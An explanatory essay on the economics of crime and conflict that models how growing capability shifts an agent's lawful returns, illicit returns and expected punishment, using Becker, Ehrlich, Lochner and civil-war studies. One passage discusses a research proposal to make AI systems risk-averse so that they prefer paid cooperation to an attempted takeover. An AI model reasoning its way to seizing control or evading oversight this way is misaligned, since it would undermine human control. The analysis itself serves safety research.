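# How capability changes legitimate returns, illicit returns and expected sanctions

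## The choice between lawful gain and harmful gain

Economists, criminologists and, more recently, AI researchers have asked whether greater ability makes a person, firm, state or AI system more or less likely to harm others for gain. Two common intuitions about this contradict each other.

According to the first view, able agents have better lawful options. A surgeon who robs a pharmacy risks her career for a sum she could earn in a few days, while someone with no prospect of work risks much less. Crime figures seem to support this view. In *Economics of Criminal Behavior*, a survey of the field, Eide (1997) reasons that people who can earn only low wages should be over-represented among offenders, and notes that the statistics show they are.

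The second intuition is that able agents do more damage and get away with it more often. An accountant who is good at faking invoices can steal more than a burglar and may never be investigated. The police rarely investigate elite white-collar crime, according to New Economic Perspectives' *Gary Becker’s Imperialistic Blunders about Crime* (2014), and nobody knows how much fraud there is. If that is right, the statistics behind the first intuition partly reflect who gets caught.

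The first intuition rests on opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative an agent gives up by choosing something else. The economist Gary Becker gave an everyday example in his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992). Late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University, he had to choose between a paid parking lot and an illegal space on the street. He weighed the likelihood and size of a ticket against the price of the lot, parked on the street, and got no ticket. The opportunity cost of parking illegally was the value of a space with no risk of a fine, minus the lot's fee. If the university had kept a free space for him by the door, parking illegally would have meant giving up something better, even if the street space, the fine and the chance of a ticket had stayed the same.

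### Becker's model

By then Becker had turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of crime, published in 1968 and reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (1974). Most intellectual discussion at the time attributed crime to mental illness or social oppression. Becker proposed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility measures how much a person values an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On this account, offenders face different benefits and costs from other people and need not have unusual motives.

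Durlauf and Nagin lay the choice out as three possible outcomes: no crime, a crime that goes unpunished, and a crime that the offender pays for. Write L for what the agent gets by staying within the rules, G for the gain from the offence, p for the chance of punishment and S for what punishment takes away. Offending is then the better bet when

(1 − p) × U(G) + p × U(G − S) > U(L)

where U converts an amount of money, or anything with a money equivalent, into utility. The left side is Becker's own formula in different letters. An agent who values every extra dollar equally is risk-neutral, and for such an agent U drops out and the left side shrinks to G − pS. Restraint is the better bet when

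L ≥ G − pS

The definitions matter, because a good deal of confusion comes from putting the same thing under two letters.

- L, the legitimate return, is what the agent gets from its best permitted course of action and gives up by choosing the harmful one.
- G, the illicit return, is the gain from the best harmful or forbidden course, before any punishment.
- p is the probability that someone detects the offence, identifies the agent and carries out the punishment. A theft that everybody notices and nobody can pin on the thief has a p of zero.
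- S, the sanction, is everything the agent loses through punishment, including confiscated gains and lost future earnings.

The restraint margin is M = L − G + pS, where pS is the expected sanction. M favours restraint when it is positive and the offence when it is negative.

*Crime and Economic Incentives* (Draca and Machin, 2015) assumes that a convicted offender loses the whole haul, and counts the penalty separately. Here S includes both, which gives the same answer for a risk-neutral agent.

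Suppose a bookkeeper can spend a free weekend either doing a client's accounts for $400 or forging invoices worth $1,000. She estimates a 10% chance of being punished for the forgery, which would cost her the $1,000 she took plus $7,000 in fines and lost business. The expected sanction is 10% of $8,000, or $800, so the forgery is worth $200 to her. The honest work is worth $400, which gives it a margin of +$200 over the forgery.

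Suppose her character stays the same, but training teaches her to hide the entries well enough to halve the chance of punishment. The expected sanction falls to $400, the forgery is worth $600, and the margin is −$200. If the same training also lets her charge $700 for the honest weekend, the margin rises to +$100.

The model has been partly successful in describing behaviour. Chalfin and McCrary's *Criminal Deterrence* (2017) finds considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and to attractive lawful jobs, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of punishment.

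### What the comparison leaves out

The restraint margin measures the agent's self-interest and has no term for harm to the victim, so the bookkeeper's margin is the same whether her forgeries inconvenience a large company or bankrupt a small one. A negative margin does not make an offence permissible, nor does the agent deserve credit for a positive one.

A negative margin also does not mean that the agent will offend. Becker said in his Nobel lecture that moral considerations keep many people from committing crimes that would be profitable and carry no danger of detection. Eide accounts for this by counting guilt against the gains from crime, but a comparison that includes guilt can be made to fit almost any behaviour after the fact. It is cleaner to treat inhibition, meaning an agent's aversion to the harmful act itself, separately from the four terms.

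The quantities are also the agent's own estimates. Eide defines the probability in Becker's formula as the subjective probability of capture and conviction, and the agent can get it wrong. If the bookkeeper in the first version of the example believes her forgeries are undetectable, she compares $1,000 with $400 and goes ahead, although the true expected return from honesty was $200 higher. A punishment she has never heard of does not deter her either.

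The legitimate return, L, is easy to overstate because many offences do not require anyone to give up a job. High pay therefore does not necessarily mean a large L or a strong reason to obey the law. *Crime and Work* (Fagan and Freeman, 1999) argues that legal and illegal work form a continuum, and that many offenders "double up" by doing both. In the research it reviews, more than one in four young drug sellers also held legal work. Embezzlement requires a job, and burglary and robbery take so little time that they hardly compete with a working week.

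In such cases the salary belongs in S. Uggen and Wakefield (2008) argue that arrest may deter employed people more because they have a job to lose. Suppose a post is worth $50,000 and offending carries a 10% chance of a punishment that would end it. If offending meant resigning first, the post would add $50,000 to the margin. If the offender keeps the post unless convicted, it adds $5,000. If the offender can push the chance of punishment towards zero, it adds almost nothing, however good the job is.

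In the standard models of tax evasion, a person decides what share of their income to leave unreported, and receives the income either way. Eide reports that for risk-neutral people in models of this general kind, higher pay for lawful activity has no effect on crime. This follows from the opportunity-cost argument, because the evader gives up no lawful pay, so a rise in that pay does not change L.

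Draca and Machin also point out that the basic model covers a single decision, whereas many criminals offend often and build up skill at crime over years. The model suits property crime better than violence, and individuals better than gangs. It also leaves out need. MacLeod and Rivera extend it to people who believe they must reach a certain level of consumption, and show that their labour supply can bend backwards, meaning that they work more as the return falls. A higher expected sanction lowers the return to crime, so it could lead somebody who lives off crime to commit more of it.

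### Attitude to risk

Risk neutrality is a simplification. A risk-averse agent can choose differently given the same four numbers, because it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. This is usually because each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. A risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble.

When the bookkeeper is most tempted, honest work pays $400, the chance of punishment is 5%, and forgery is better by $200 on average. Risk aversion can change her choice. A common textbook form of it sets utility equal to the square root of total wealth. If she has $7,000 in savings, all of which she would lose if convicted, honest work gives a utility of about 86.0 and forgery about 85.0, so she stays honest. With $20,000 in savings, the figures are 142.8 and 143.4, so she forges the invoices. The offence, the odds and the penalty are the same in both cases, but the penalty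 would take only part of the larger savings.

Economists usually assume that people mind a gamble of a given size less as they grow richer. Under that assumption, Eide concludes, higher income from any source tends to increase crime, because the same punishment hurts less. Success at lawful work raises what an agent gives up by offending, but the wealth it brings can also make the agent more willing to risk punishment.

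Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2022), in *Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, matched young men's choices in experiments to administrative crime records. The most risk-tolerant were 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to have offended than the most risk-averse, a gap half the size of the one for cognitive skills. Risk tolerance predicted property offences in particular. Self-control problems better predicted violent, drug and sexual offences, which seem less likely to result from weighing gains and losses.

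Eide notes that Brown and Reynolds showed in 1973 that offenders who respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity do not necessarily like risk, if one measures outcomes from their starting wealth. Becker had inferred a taste for risk from judges' common claim that certainty deters more, because in his formula a risk-neutral offender responds equally to a 10% rise in the probability of punishment and a 10% rise in the penalty. Conviction costs the bookkeeper the $1,000 haul as well as the $7,000 penalty. A 10% rise in the probability therefore raises her expected sanction by 10%, but a 10% rise in the penalty raises it by only 8.75%, so she would respond more to the probability even if she were risk-neutral.

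Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an AI system that could either work for pay or try to seize control. If a risk-neutral system thought a takeover had a 50% chance of success, it would need an offer of more than half the universe's resources to prefer cooperation. The paper proposes training AI systems so that extra resources quickly lose their value to them. With the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is wealth in dollars, $394 already yields about 98% of the maximum possible utility. Such a system would therefore prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of all the universe's resources. The lawful return is also uncertain, because the AI may doubt that anyone will pay, so its choice depends almost entirely on whether it thinks payment or a successful takeover is more likely.

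Risk aversion does not always favour good behaviour, however, because it favours the safer option, and petty theft can be very safe. Forethought points out that an excessively risk-averse system would choose a 99% chance of stealing $10 over a 51% chance of earning $394 by cooperating.

The rest of this analysis uses the risk-neutral form because it makes each term easier to follow separately. For a cautious agent with a secure lawful income, this form will tend to understate the case for restraint.

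### Capability in all four terms

Becker noted that the chance of conviction, the punishment and the other influences on offending probably differ a good deal between people, because of differences in traits such as intelligence, education and wealth. He then used averages "for simplicity". That was reasonable for studying how much a society should spend on police, but averages leave out the differences that matter when studying what happens as an agent becomes more able.

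Let c stand for capability, an agent's general power to achieve its aims, lawful or not. The restraint margin becomes

M(c) = L(c) − G(c) + p(c)S(c)

The least controversial claim is that L depends on capability. Draca and Machin treat the legal wage as a function of education and other determinants of earning power. They also count a rise in criminal productivity as a rise in the return to crime, so G depends on capability too. The planning and persuasion skills that make a good sales director would also help a swindler. Capability affects p because, as Eide observes, some people are better at concealing an offence and eluding the police, and some defend themselves better in court or hire better lawyers. It also affects S because, as Becker noted, a prison sentence of a given length generally costs more to someone who could have earned more outside.

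Increases in L and S widen the margin, while an increase in G or a fall in p narrows it. Someone who assumes that ability affects only lawful wages will conclude that it makes people less likely to choose harmful gain, while someone who considers only its effects on illicit gain and the chance of escape will conclude the opposite. Isaac Ehrlich, who extended Becker's model, recognized this problem with education, which can make a person better at both fraud and honest work.

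## Why relative growth decides the outcome

Ehrlich (1975), in *On the Relation between Education and Crime*, took education to mean schooling, lawful training and other signs of marketable skill. He argued that it raises lawful pay, the takings from some crimes and what a person loses by spending a year in prison. It may also make a person better at what he called self-protection, which includes covering up the offence, "fixing" police and witnesses, and hiring lawyers. Because some of these effects discourage crime and others encourage it, Ehrlich concluded that the overall effect "cannot be determined a priori". It depends on how large each effect is.

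Ehrlich illustrated the point with two extreme cases. If education were completely general, it would raise lawful wages, criminal wages, the losses from punishment and the value of time spent on neither work nor crime by the same proportion, without changing the chances of punishment or unemployment. More education would then give a person no new reason to shift time between work and crime, so it would not deter her. If education were useful only in lawful work, it would raise lawful wages and the losses from imprisonment but not the takings from crime, which Ehrlich expected to reduce offending. A skill useful only in crime, such as safe-cracking, would have the opposite effect, but years of schooling do not measure such skills.

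Ehrlich used these extremes to sort offences, though he did not think any real pair of occupations matched them. The takings from robbery, burglary and car theft depend mainly on what the victims own, so an educated burglar has little advantage over an uneducated one. Fraud, forgery and embezzlement reward education much as lawful work does. He therefore expected people who commit them to be better educated than burglars and to start later in life. US arrest figures for 1960 agree with the prediction about age. People aged 15 to 19 made up 59% of the males arrested for car theft and 36% for burglary, but only 5% for embezzlement and fraud.

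Schooling is harder to assess. Male state prisoners aged 25 and over had a median of 8.5 years of school, compared with 11.0 for men of the same age in the civilian labour force. But the prisoners' figure is close to those for labourers (8.3 years) and machine operatives (9.1), the occupations that prisoners most often gave as their own. Ehrlich also warned that education probably lowers the chance of arrest and conviction, so prison figures may understate offenders' schooling.

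### The slope of the margin

The restraint margin, M = L − G + pS, gives a way to keep track of these effects. Let M′ stand for the slope of the margin, which is the rate at which M changes as capability increases, and let L′, G′, p′ and S′ be the same for the four terms. L and G contribute L′ and −G′ directly. The expected sanction is a product, so it can change because the chance of punishment moves (p′S) or because the sanction does (pS′). Adding everything up gives

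M′ = L′ − G′ + p′S + pS′

L′ and G′ are normally both positive, so the first term raises the margin and the second, which is subtracted, lowers it.

If capable agents are harder to catch, p′ is negative and so is p′S. The size of this term depends on S, so a small improvement in concealment lowers the expected sanction most when the punishment is heavy. The last term, pS′, is positive if capable agents have more to lose, but even a large increase in what they stand to lose adds little when p is small. The expected sanction grows only if S rises enough to more than offset the fall in p. If S doubles and p halves, the expected sanction stays the same.

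Training raised the bookkeeper's honest fee, which added $300 to her margin. It also made her better at concealment, which lowered her chance of punishment and cut the expected sanction by $400. Her margin therefore shrank by $100, even though she earned much more from honest work.

The claim that restraint wins if lawful returns grow faster than illicit ones is ambiguous, because "faster" can refer to dollars or percentages. The slope measures growth in dollars, but people usually describe growth in percentages. Suppose there is no punishment, and an agent can earn $100 lawfully or $10 by theft. Each step up in capability raises the lawful return by 5% and the illicit return by 10%. The first step adds $5 to the lawful return and $1 to the illicit one, so the lawful margin widens even though the return to theft has the higher growth rate. The margin keeps widening for 35 steps, then shrinks,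 and by step 50 theft pays more. If growth rates stay constant, the return with the higher percentage rate eventually becomes larger, but the margin can move in the opposite direction for many steps first.

### Neutral growth

Ehrlich's case of completely general education is an example of neutral growth, in which capability raises L, G and S in the same proportion and leaves p unchanged. Call the starting values L₀, G₀ and S₀, and suppose that growth multiplies each of them by k. Then

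M = kL₀ − kG₀ + p(kS₀) = k(L₀ − G₀ + pS₀) = kM₀

Because k is positive, M always has the same sign as M₀. An agent that was better off showing restraint at the start remains so at any level of capability, and the same is true of an agent that was better off offending. Capability alone therefore does not tend to make restraint more or less attractive, and a reversal requires some departure from neutrality.

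Proportional growth changes the size of the margin but not its sign. If the bookkeeper's fees, hauls and potential losses all grow tenfold, a margin of +$200 becomes +$2,000, and a margin of −$200 becomes −$2,000. This can change what she does. Suppose she dislikes forgery enough to turn down any advantage from it below $500. She then refuses to forge at −$200 but forges at −$2,000, unless her dislike has grown along with the stakes.

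Neutrality is also easily lost when some penalties don't rise with income. Ehrlich considered what would happen to property crime if everybody's income in a US state rose by the same proportion. There would be more to steal, lawful work would pay better, and a year in prison would cost more in lost wages. If prison were the only punishment, he reasoned, crime might not change. But he roughly estimated that the courts punished 77% of people convicted of burglary and larceny, and 82% of those convicted of car theft, without sending them to state or federal prison. The losses from those punishments need not rise with wages. He therefore expected more property crime in states with higher median incomes, holding inequality and the likelihood and length of imprisonment constant.

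The bookkeeper's case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose her honest fee and the forged invoices grow tenfold, to $4,000 and $10,000, while the fines and lost business stay at $7,000. Conviction now costs her $17,000 including the haul, so at a 10% chance the expected sanction is $1,700. Her margin is −$4,300, compared with +$2,000 under neutral growth, because the fines and lost business did not grow with the fee and the haul, even though neither the law nor its enforcement has weakened.

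### Lochner's rule

Lochner's *Education, Work, and Crime* (2004) turned Ehrlich's informal account into a model of a whole working life. In each period, people divide their time between lawful work, learning and crime to maximize their lifetime earnings. People in prison live on a minimal income and can do none of the three until their release, and their skills may decay in the meantime.

With some simplifying assumptions, the model yields a rule for whether somebody commits any crime at all. The effect of skill on that decision has the sign of

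χ − w − πβγ₁

Here χ is what an extra unit of skill adds to the return from an hour of crime, and w is what the same unit adds to an hour's lawful pay. The chance that an hour of crime leads to prison is π. A unit of skill also adds γ₁ to the future earnings that prison would take away, and β discounts that loss because it comes later. Skill reduces crime when the whole expression is negative, or in other words when

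w + πβγ₁ > χ

This is the slope of the restraint margin in different notation. The lawful wage w corresponds to L′, the criminal payoff χ to G′, and πβγ₁ to pS′.

If lawful work rewards skill more than crime does, the condition holds whatever the courts do. Lochner assumed this was true of common street crimes such as theft and drug dealing, and set the criminal return to skill at zero for them. Forgery, fraud and embezzlement do reward skill. His data broadly support this distinction, since education is associated with less street crime but not as clearly with less white-collar crime.

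When skill raises the returns to crime more than the returns to work, its effect on crime depends on expected punishment. Suppose a unit of skill adds $20 to an hour of lawful work and $25 to an hour of fraud. Each hour of fraud carries a 0.1% chance of prison, and the unit of skill adds $7,500, in today's money, to what the offender would lose by going to prison. Skill then adds $7.50 to the expected loss from an hour of fraud. That loss and the $20 gain from lawful work total $27.50, which exceeds the $25 gain from fraud, so skill reduces fraud. If less effective policing lowers the chance of prison to 0.04%, the added expected loss is $3, the total falls to $23, and skill increases fraud. The same training programme could therefore reduce fraud in a well-policed city and increase it in a badly policed one.

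Lochner's rule also assumes that each hour of crime takes an hour the person could have spent working. An embezzler who steals during paid hours gives up no wages, so w drops out of the condition. The example then compares only $7.50 with $25, and skill makes embezzlement more attractive even with the better police.

The rule has no term corresponding to p′S because, in Lochner's model, the chance of prison depends only on how much time a person spends on crime. A skilled offender and a clumsy one who put in the same hours run the same risk. Lochner (1999), in an earlier version of *Education, Work, and Crime*, justified this by citing estimates by Peterson, Braiker and Polich that the probability of arrest per crime is constant across criminals of different ages and criminal backgrounds. These estimates are weak support, since neither age nor a criminal record measures education. They are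 also hard to reconcile with Ehrlich's view that older and more experienced offenders were better at avoiding arrest.

The omission could easily change the answer. If prison and fines together would cost the fraudster in the well-policed city $200,000, a unit of skill that lowers the hourly chance of prison from 0.1% to 0.098% saves about $4 an hour. Fraud then gains $29 from the extra skill while lawful work still gains only $27.50, so cutting the chance of prison by one-fiftieth is enough to reverse the effect of education. Economists have since built models in which offenders spend effort on avoiding detection, but Lochner's condition by itself tends to make skill look safer than it is.

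### Two agents with the same starting point

Two imaginary agents can each get 10 by lawful means and 14 by harmful ones when their capability is 1. They differ in how those returns grow with capability and in whether anyone can punish them.

For the first agent, L = 10c, G = 14c and S = 40c, so all three grow in proportion to capability. The chance of punishment is p = 0.3/c, which means that doubling the agent's capability halves the chance of catching it. The expected sanction is 0.3/c × 40c, or 12, at every level. The margin is therefore

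M = 10c − 14c + 12 = 12 − 4c

and it reaches zero at c = 3.

| Capability | L | G | S | p | pS | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 40 | 30% | 12 | +8 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 | 80 | 15% | 12 | +4 |
| 3 | 30 | 42 | 120 | 10% | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | 70 | 200 | 6% | 12 | −8 |

The advantage of harm over lawful work, G − L, grows from 4 to 20 while the expected sanction does not grow. A legislator looking only at the S column might miss this, because the punishment keeps pace with the gains from harm. In the slope, pS′ is 12/c and p′S is −12/c, so they cancel and leave L′ − G′, which is −4.

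If the chance of punishment had stayed at 30%, the margin would have been 8c, which is positive at every level of capability, so growth would not have changed the outcome. The reversal comes entirely from the agent's growing ability to escape punishment. Restraint is the better bet as long as the chance of punishment, p, exceeds (G − L)/S, which here is 4c/40c, or 10%, regardless of capability. If p fell more slowly, as 0.3/√c, the reversal would still happen, but at a capability of 9 instead of 3.

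Nobody can punish the second agent at all. Its lawful return is again 10c, but its illicit return is 14√c, so it has to become four times as capable to double its haul. That could happen if there were only so much worth stealing. The margin is

M = 10c − 14√c

which is zero when √c = 1.4, or c = 1.96. Below that level harm is the better bet and above it restraint is. At a capability of 1 the margin is −4, at 4 it is +12, and at 9 it is +48.

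So the agent with no police to fear ends up better off behaving, while the one that faces ever larger punishments ends up better off doing harm. Punishment still matters, because without it the first agent's margin would be negative from the start. The second agent would lose its reason for restraint if it could offend and still keep its lawful return, as a tax evader can.

The second example also shows why judging from a trend is risky. The margin's slope is 10 − 7/√c, which turns positive at a capability of 0.49, but the margin stays negative until 1.96. Between those levels, an observer would see the agent's incentives improve steadily even though harm was still the better choice for the agent.

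### Margins that cross zero more than once

In both examples, once the agent has some capability, the better option changes at only one level of capability. This follows from the formulas and need not hold in other cases. A margin can return to zero if its slope changes sign, which can happen when different terms dominate at different levels of capability.

Suppose that nobody can punish an agent with a lawful return of 10c, and that its illicit return is 16 + c². The 16 comes from petty theft that anyone could manage. The c² comes from schemes in which the agent's skills reinforce one another, so that doubling its capability quadruples the haul. The margin is

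M = 10c − 16 − c² = −(c − 2)(c − 8)

Below a capability of 2, the agent earns so little from lawful work that petty theft is worth more. Between 2 and 8, lawful work is worth more. Above 8, the elaborate schemes make harm worth more again. The value of lawful work minus the value of harm is −7 at a capability of 1, +9 at 5 and −16 at 10.

Someone who studied this agent only at capability levels between 2 and 5 would correctly find that more capability always strengthened the case for restraint, but would be wrong to extrapolate that finding to 10. There is little sign of this in data from the middle of the range, because the c² term is still small there compared with its value at higher capability.

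Institutions can make the margin cross zero more times. If an agent becomes prominent enough for regulators to start watching it, p may jump and raise the margin back above zero, at least until the agent learns to evade the regulators too. So whether capability favours restraint may depend on the range of capability considered, even for one agent and one type of offence.

### The same cancellation in civil war

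Economists who study civil war face this problem at the scale of whole countries. *Civil War* (Blattman and Miguel, 2010), a survey of the research, describes the link between low income and civil war as one of the most robust in the literature, but cautions that war also makes countries poor. A popular explanation for the link is opportunity cost. People with bad jobs, or none, give up little by joining a rebellion, but in a poor country they also have less to win.

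The standard tool here is the contest model, in which a government and a rebel group each divide their resources between producing and fighting. The better-armed side is more likely to win, and the winner takes what both have produced. General prosperity raises both the value of the work that fighters give up and the value of the prize. Blattman and Miguel credit the political scientist James Fearon with noting that these two effects can cancel. For example, if the state gets all its revenue from taxes on citizens' incomes, income may have no effect on the amount of conflict.

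In a hypothetical country, a million workers each earn $1,000 and pay a tenth of it in tax, which gives the state $100 million. A rebel army of 10,000 has a 5% chance of capturing that revenue, so each fighter can expect $500, compared with $900 after tax from working. If every income doubles, the figures become $1,000 and $1,800, and work still pays 1.8 times as much as rebellion. This is neutral growth, and it would also have left rebellion ahead if rebellion had paid more to begin with.

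The effects cancel only if the prize and the wage rise together. Blattman and Miguel note that this can fail if revenue does not rise in proportion to income, or if people value extra money less as they grow richer. It also fails if the state has income that does not come from its citizens' work. If the country in the example receives $100 million a year in oil royalties and wages stay at $1,000, a fighter can expect $1,000, while working still brings in $900.

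*Economic Shocks and Civil War* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2009) uses a formal model to separate two patterns that people often run together: poor countries have more civil wars, and wars tend to follow sudden falls in income. It finds that a low opportunity cost of fighting explains why wars follow falls in income, but not why poor countries have more wars. According to *Mutual Fears and Civil War*, iiG's outline of their research project, it doesn't explain the higher number of wars in poor countries because, in models of this kind, the returns from seizing wealth rise with income along with the cost of fighting.

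The difference is one of timing. Blattman and Miguel give the model's condition for peace, which in slightly altered notation is

θ[1 − 2a(1 − d)] ≥ δ(aW − V)

θ is the economy's output this period, a is an attacker's chance of winning, and d is the share of output that war destroys. W is the value of the future to a side that has won, V is its value if peace continues, and δ is the weight people put on the future. The left side is the income a group expects to give up now by attacking, and the right side is what it expects to gain later.

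If a is 60% and d is 30%, attacking sacrifices 16% of θ. When θ is 100 and the expected future gain is 8, the sacrifice is 16 and peace holds. If the economy then shrinks permanently by 60%, the sacrifice falls to 6.4, but the future gain also falls, to 3.2, and peace still holds. If the 60% fall is only a bad harvest, the sacrifice is again 6.4, but the gain is still 8 because the future that the winner would control has not lost value. Attacking is then the better choice. For plausible values, a bad enough temporary shock always has this effect. Chassang and Padró i Miquel add that the risk of attack is greater when neither side knows exactly how bad things are, because each then has reason to fear that the other will attack.

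Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2008), in *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals*, asked which kinds of prosperity break the cancellation. Their model has two industries and a third group of people who live by taking what the industries produce. Workers move between honest work and taking until both pay the same. In equilibrium, the share of the economy's income that the takers get equals the share they would have earned by working:

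share taken = (wage × number of takers) / total income

The number of takers depends on the wage relative to total income. If wages and the return on capital both double, this ratio stays the same, and so does the number of takers. Each taker gets less as the number of takers grows, so a rise in the ratio draws people back into honest work, and a fall drives them out of it.

A boom in a labour-intensive industry, such as coffee, reduces conflict because it raises wages by more than it raises the wealth available to steal. A boom in a capital-intensive industry, such as oil, increases conflict because the industry expands without hiring many people while the labour-intensive industry contracts, so wages fall relative to the wealth available to steal. This argument assumes that stealing is more labour-intensive than the economy as a whole, which seems reasonable for car thieves and guerrillas.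 Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a study of Colombia by Dube and Vargas, who found that conflict increased when the price of coffee fell and when the price of oil rose.

More recent evidence supports the part about labour. Ciccone (2025), in *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War*, examined 118 low- and middle-income countries between 1957 and 2007. A rise of one standard deviation in the agricultural price measure, a fairly typical upward swing, reduced the likelihood of a civil war starting by about 30%. The measure holds each country's mix of exports fixed so that it captures only price changes. When Ciccone let the mix vary over time, as some earlier researchers had, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Holding the mix fixed seems the better choice, because the approach of war may itself reduce a country's exports.

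The evidence on oil and minerals is more mixed. Ciccone reports that a 2021 meta-analysis by Blair and colleagues linked higher prices for oil, gas and minerals from small-scale mining to a greater risk of armed conflict, but found no effect for commercially mined minerals. In Ciccone's own data, price rises for minerals, metals, oil and gas mostly had no significant effect on the outbreak of civil war, possibly because he had to combine them in a single index.

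## How capability raises legitimate returns

The coffee studies examine pay that rises across a whole region, but one person's pay more often rises because she becomes more skilled. In Lochner's model, greater skill discourages street crime because she gives up more pay for each hour she spends on it and would lose more future earnings if imprisoned.

Both effects depend on crime taking time. In *Education Policy and Crime*, Lochner (2011) counts the time spent planning an offence, waiting for an opportunity, carrying it out and avoiding arrest, as well as time in court and in prison. Expected prison time can be by far the largest part. In US figures for 2000, about 1.5% of burglaries led to prison or jail, for an estimated 29 months, or an average of 13 days per burglary. The average was 135 days for a robbery and less than a day and a half for an ordinary theft. Days in prison or jail belong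 to the expected sanction, and only the hours spent on the offence itself affect L.

Many offenders also have jobs, so higher pay may change how much crime they commit as well as whether they commit any. *The Effect of Education on Crime* (Lochner and Moretti, 2002) uses a model in which each further hour of crime brings in less than the one before. Suppose the first hour of theft each week pays at a rate of $30, and the rate falls by $2 with each hour spent stealing. Someone who can earn $14 an hour legally would stop stealing after eight hours, when the two rates meet. At $20 an hour she would stop after five, and at more than $30 she would never start. An expected punishment of $4 per hour of theft would cut two hours from either total.

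### What a trainee gives up

A young person's wage can understate the value of her time. Suppose two 18-year-olds both earn $10 an hour. One packs boxes in a warehouse. The other is a trainee electrician who could do $20 worth of work in an hour, but she spends half of each shift learning, so her employer pays her $10. If she skips an hour to go stealing, she loses the $10 and half an hour of training. She presumably values that training at about $10 or more, because she accepted lower pay to get it, so she gives up about $20 or more in total, at least twice as much as the packer would.

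In Lochner's 2004 model the relationship is

observed wage = potential wage × (1 − share of working time spent learning)

By some estimates, young workers spend as much as 50–60% of their time on the job learning, and the most skilled spend the most. Young people's wages therefore differ less than their skills do.

This may explain a puzzle in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which has followed 12,686 Americans since 1979. Average wages for 17-year-old men were similar regardless of their scores on the Armed Forces Qualifying Test, which measures verbal and mathematical ability. But crime was nearly three times as common in the lowest-scoring quarter as in the highest. If current wages measured what these young men had to lose, the two groups should have committed crime at similar rates. Lochner estimated that the top quarter had about 50% more marketable skill than the bottom quarter.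 His model assumes that people invest in skills as the theory describes, so the estimate shows that the theory can account for the difference in crime, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

Among men aged 20 to 23 who had left school, those who had reported no crime also had faster wage growth between 1980 and 1985. Their wages grew by 4.7% a year, compared with 4.3% for men who had committed property crimes and 1.3% for men who had committed violent ones. Men with better prospects may have been more careful to avoid crime, or crime may have damaged the others' prospects.

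If expected future pay affects crime, a policy that raises only current pay can increase crime later. Lochner argues that a temporary wage subsidy for young workers would reduce crime while it lasted, but could increase it afterwards. To earn the subsidized wage, some teenagers would leave school or train less, so they would have fewer skills when the subsidy ended. A permanent subsidy would make skills more valuable, so he expects it to reduce street crime more over time.

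Lochner also compares recent US data with figures from the late 1820s, when the statistician Adolphe Quetelet found that men's rates of property crime fell by less than 7% between their late teens and early thirties. In the US data, arrest rates for property crime fall by more than 75% over the same ages. He attributes the smaller fall in the 1820s to people building up fewer skills as they grew older. Policing and record-keeping have also changed since then, so the comparison is only suggestive.

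### Schooling, test scores and street crime

The survey asked about crime in 1980. Among men aged 20 to 23, 33% of those with 10 or 11 years of schooling reported some income from crime, compared with 24% of high-school graduates who stopped there and 17% of those who went on to college. Lochner counted men who did not answer as having criminal income, because they later went to jail even more often than those who admitted to it. Leaving them out made little difference to the results.

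After adjustment for test scores, family background and local conditions, high-school graduates were still about 9 percentage points less likely than dropouts to report criminal income. But the difference was already visible at age 15, when the respondents were still at school, and another youth survey shows it at 13, so leaving school cannot have caused that early difference. Teenagers who expect to make money from crime may also see little point in studying, which would link schooling and crime even if schooling had no effect on crime.

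Lochner and Moretti tried to avoid this problem by using changes in state compulsory schooling laws. Such a law keeps some teenagers in school longer regardless of their plans or character. If nothing else relevant changed at the same time, any later difference in crime between the people it affected and those it did not is an effect of schooling. In several checks, they found that schooling rose only after the laws changed, that the laws increased high-school graduation without affecting college graduation, and that states that tightened them did not also spend more on fighting crime.

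Lochner and Moretti found that an extra year of schooling reduced the chance of being in prison at the time of the census by 0.10 percentage points for white men and 0.37 for black men. Their arrest estimates imply that a one-year increase in average schooling reduces arrests for both violent and property crime by slightly more than 10%. Because educated offenders might be better at avoiding arrest, they also checked self-reported crime in the youth survey and found that it too was lower among the better educated.

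It is less clear that higher pay is the reason. Schooling had its largest effects on arrests for murder, assault and car theft. Few people commit murder or assault for money, and neither crime takes many hours away from work. But the expected time in prison is long, at about 63 days per aggravated assault and more than 4,100 per murder. Car theft averages only three days. Lochner and Moretti accept that schooling may also make people more patient or more risk-averse, and either change could reduce crime without any rise in wages.

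Later research casts more doubt on the pay explanation. Stephens and Yang (2013), in *Compulsory Education and the Benefits of Schooling*, re-examined studies that use US schooling laws in this way. The estimated effects on wages, unemployment and divorce were no longer statistically significant once they allowed outcomes for people born in the same year to differ by region, as they might if some regions were improving their schools faster. The crime estimates may have the same weakness. And if the extra schooling did not raise wages, higher wages cannot explain the reduction in crime.

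In *Why does education reduce crime?*, Bell, Costa and Machin (2022) studied reforms between 1980 and 2010 that raised the age at which US teenagers could leave school. Crime fell, mostly because, they argue, school occupies teenagers at the ages when crime peaks, and people who get through those years without offending are less likely to offend later. Better education explained less of the fall.

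Other findings in Lochner's 2011 review fit poorly with the idea that education and training reduce crime mainly by building skills. Better schools appear to reduce crime substantially among older teenagers and young adults while barely improving their academic results. Job training for young adults reduces arrests and convictions during the programme but has negligible lasting effects. Keeping teenagers occupied with an extra day of school seems to reduce property crime but increase violent crime, probably because school brings hundreds of them together.

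The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Crime, Education, and the NLSY*, used the same youth survey to test how much of the link between education and crime reflects the kind of person who stays in school. He counted how often interviewers found each respondent in jail. Controlling for test scores left about two-thirds of the association with education. When he added attitudes and teenage behaviour, such as suspensions, drinking and running away from home, the association shrank by more than two-thirds. This may overcorrect. If failing at school causes some of the misbehaviour, controlling for it removes part of schooling's real effect.

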